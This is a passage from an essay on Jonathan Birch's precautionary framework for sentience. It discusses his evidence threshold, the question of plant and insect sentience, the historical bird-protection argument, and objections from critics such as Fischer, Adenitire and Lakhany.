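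Birch's threshold can conflict with the simple calculation of *p* × *H*. There are so many plants that even a tiny probability of suffering, multiplied by their number, could give a large total. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng defends precautions with this kind of calculation, and Birch has some sympathy with it. But Birch's framework gives no weight to possibilities below the threshold. This keeps speculative suffering from dominating policy, but it also means ignoring some suffering that might be real.

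### Criticism from both directions

Some critics fear that such frameworks protect too many animals. Fischer and colleagues defend the threshold of five criteria, but suggest changes to reduce false positives. The framework treats a criterion that an animal has clearly failed the same as one that nobody has tested, giving no credit for either. Fischer and colleagues would count a clear failure as evidence against sentience. They would also give better indicators more weight, and use evolutionary relationships to judge how far a finding in one species applies to others.

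Their main argument for the threshold is historical. In 1970 the United States extended its Animal Welfare Act to warm-blooded animals, including birds. By their count, birds met only three of the eight criteria on the research available in 1969, while cockroaches and flies now meet six. They argue that if lawmakers were right to protect birds on weaker evidence, some caution about insects is justified now.

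The comparison is less persuasive than it looks, because we may approve of the decision about birds partly in light of later research, and a good outcome does not show that the evidence was sufficient at the time. Congress also left out birds in research and agriculture, where protection would have been most expensive. The precedent therefore mainly supports cheap precautions. Fischer and colleagues partly accept this, since they say costly measures need stronger evidence.

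Other critics think Birch asks too little. The legal scholar John Adenitire argued in 2026 that Birch risks a minimal standard of protection by seeking principles that people with very different values can all accept. Adenitire prefers animal rights, though he concedes that governments are less likely to adopt them. The two disagree more about what we owe to sentient animals than about the evidence. Birch would answer that his principles set a minimum and leave people free to do more. However, a citizens' panel could decide that no precaution is proportionate, and Birch says he would accept that verdict as public policy, though not in his private life.

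In *Walking the Tightrope* (2026), the philosopher Farhan Lakhany makes the objection that matters most for plants. Birch accepts that a reasonable person may hold that all living things are conscious, but he excludes plants and single cells for lack of a kind of evidence that is irrelevant on that view. Lakhany concludes that Birch's framework cannot both stay neutral between theories and guide action. A neutral framework would have to treat every living thing as a candidate for sentience, so it would rule nothing out. Relying on this kind of evidence means favouring some theories over others.

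Birch (2025) stresses in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* that we have to make decisions while people still disagree about what sentience is. On his account, someone who thinks all life is conscious can accept the exclusion by admitting that this view is speculative for now. Lakhany is right that this is a substantial concession, so the framework is not fully neutral. But hospitals already ask for the same concession when doctors remove organs from registered donors whose brains have died while their hearts and many other cells still work, and no court stops them on the grounds that living tissue might feel.
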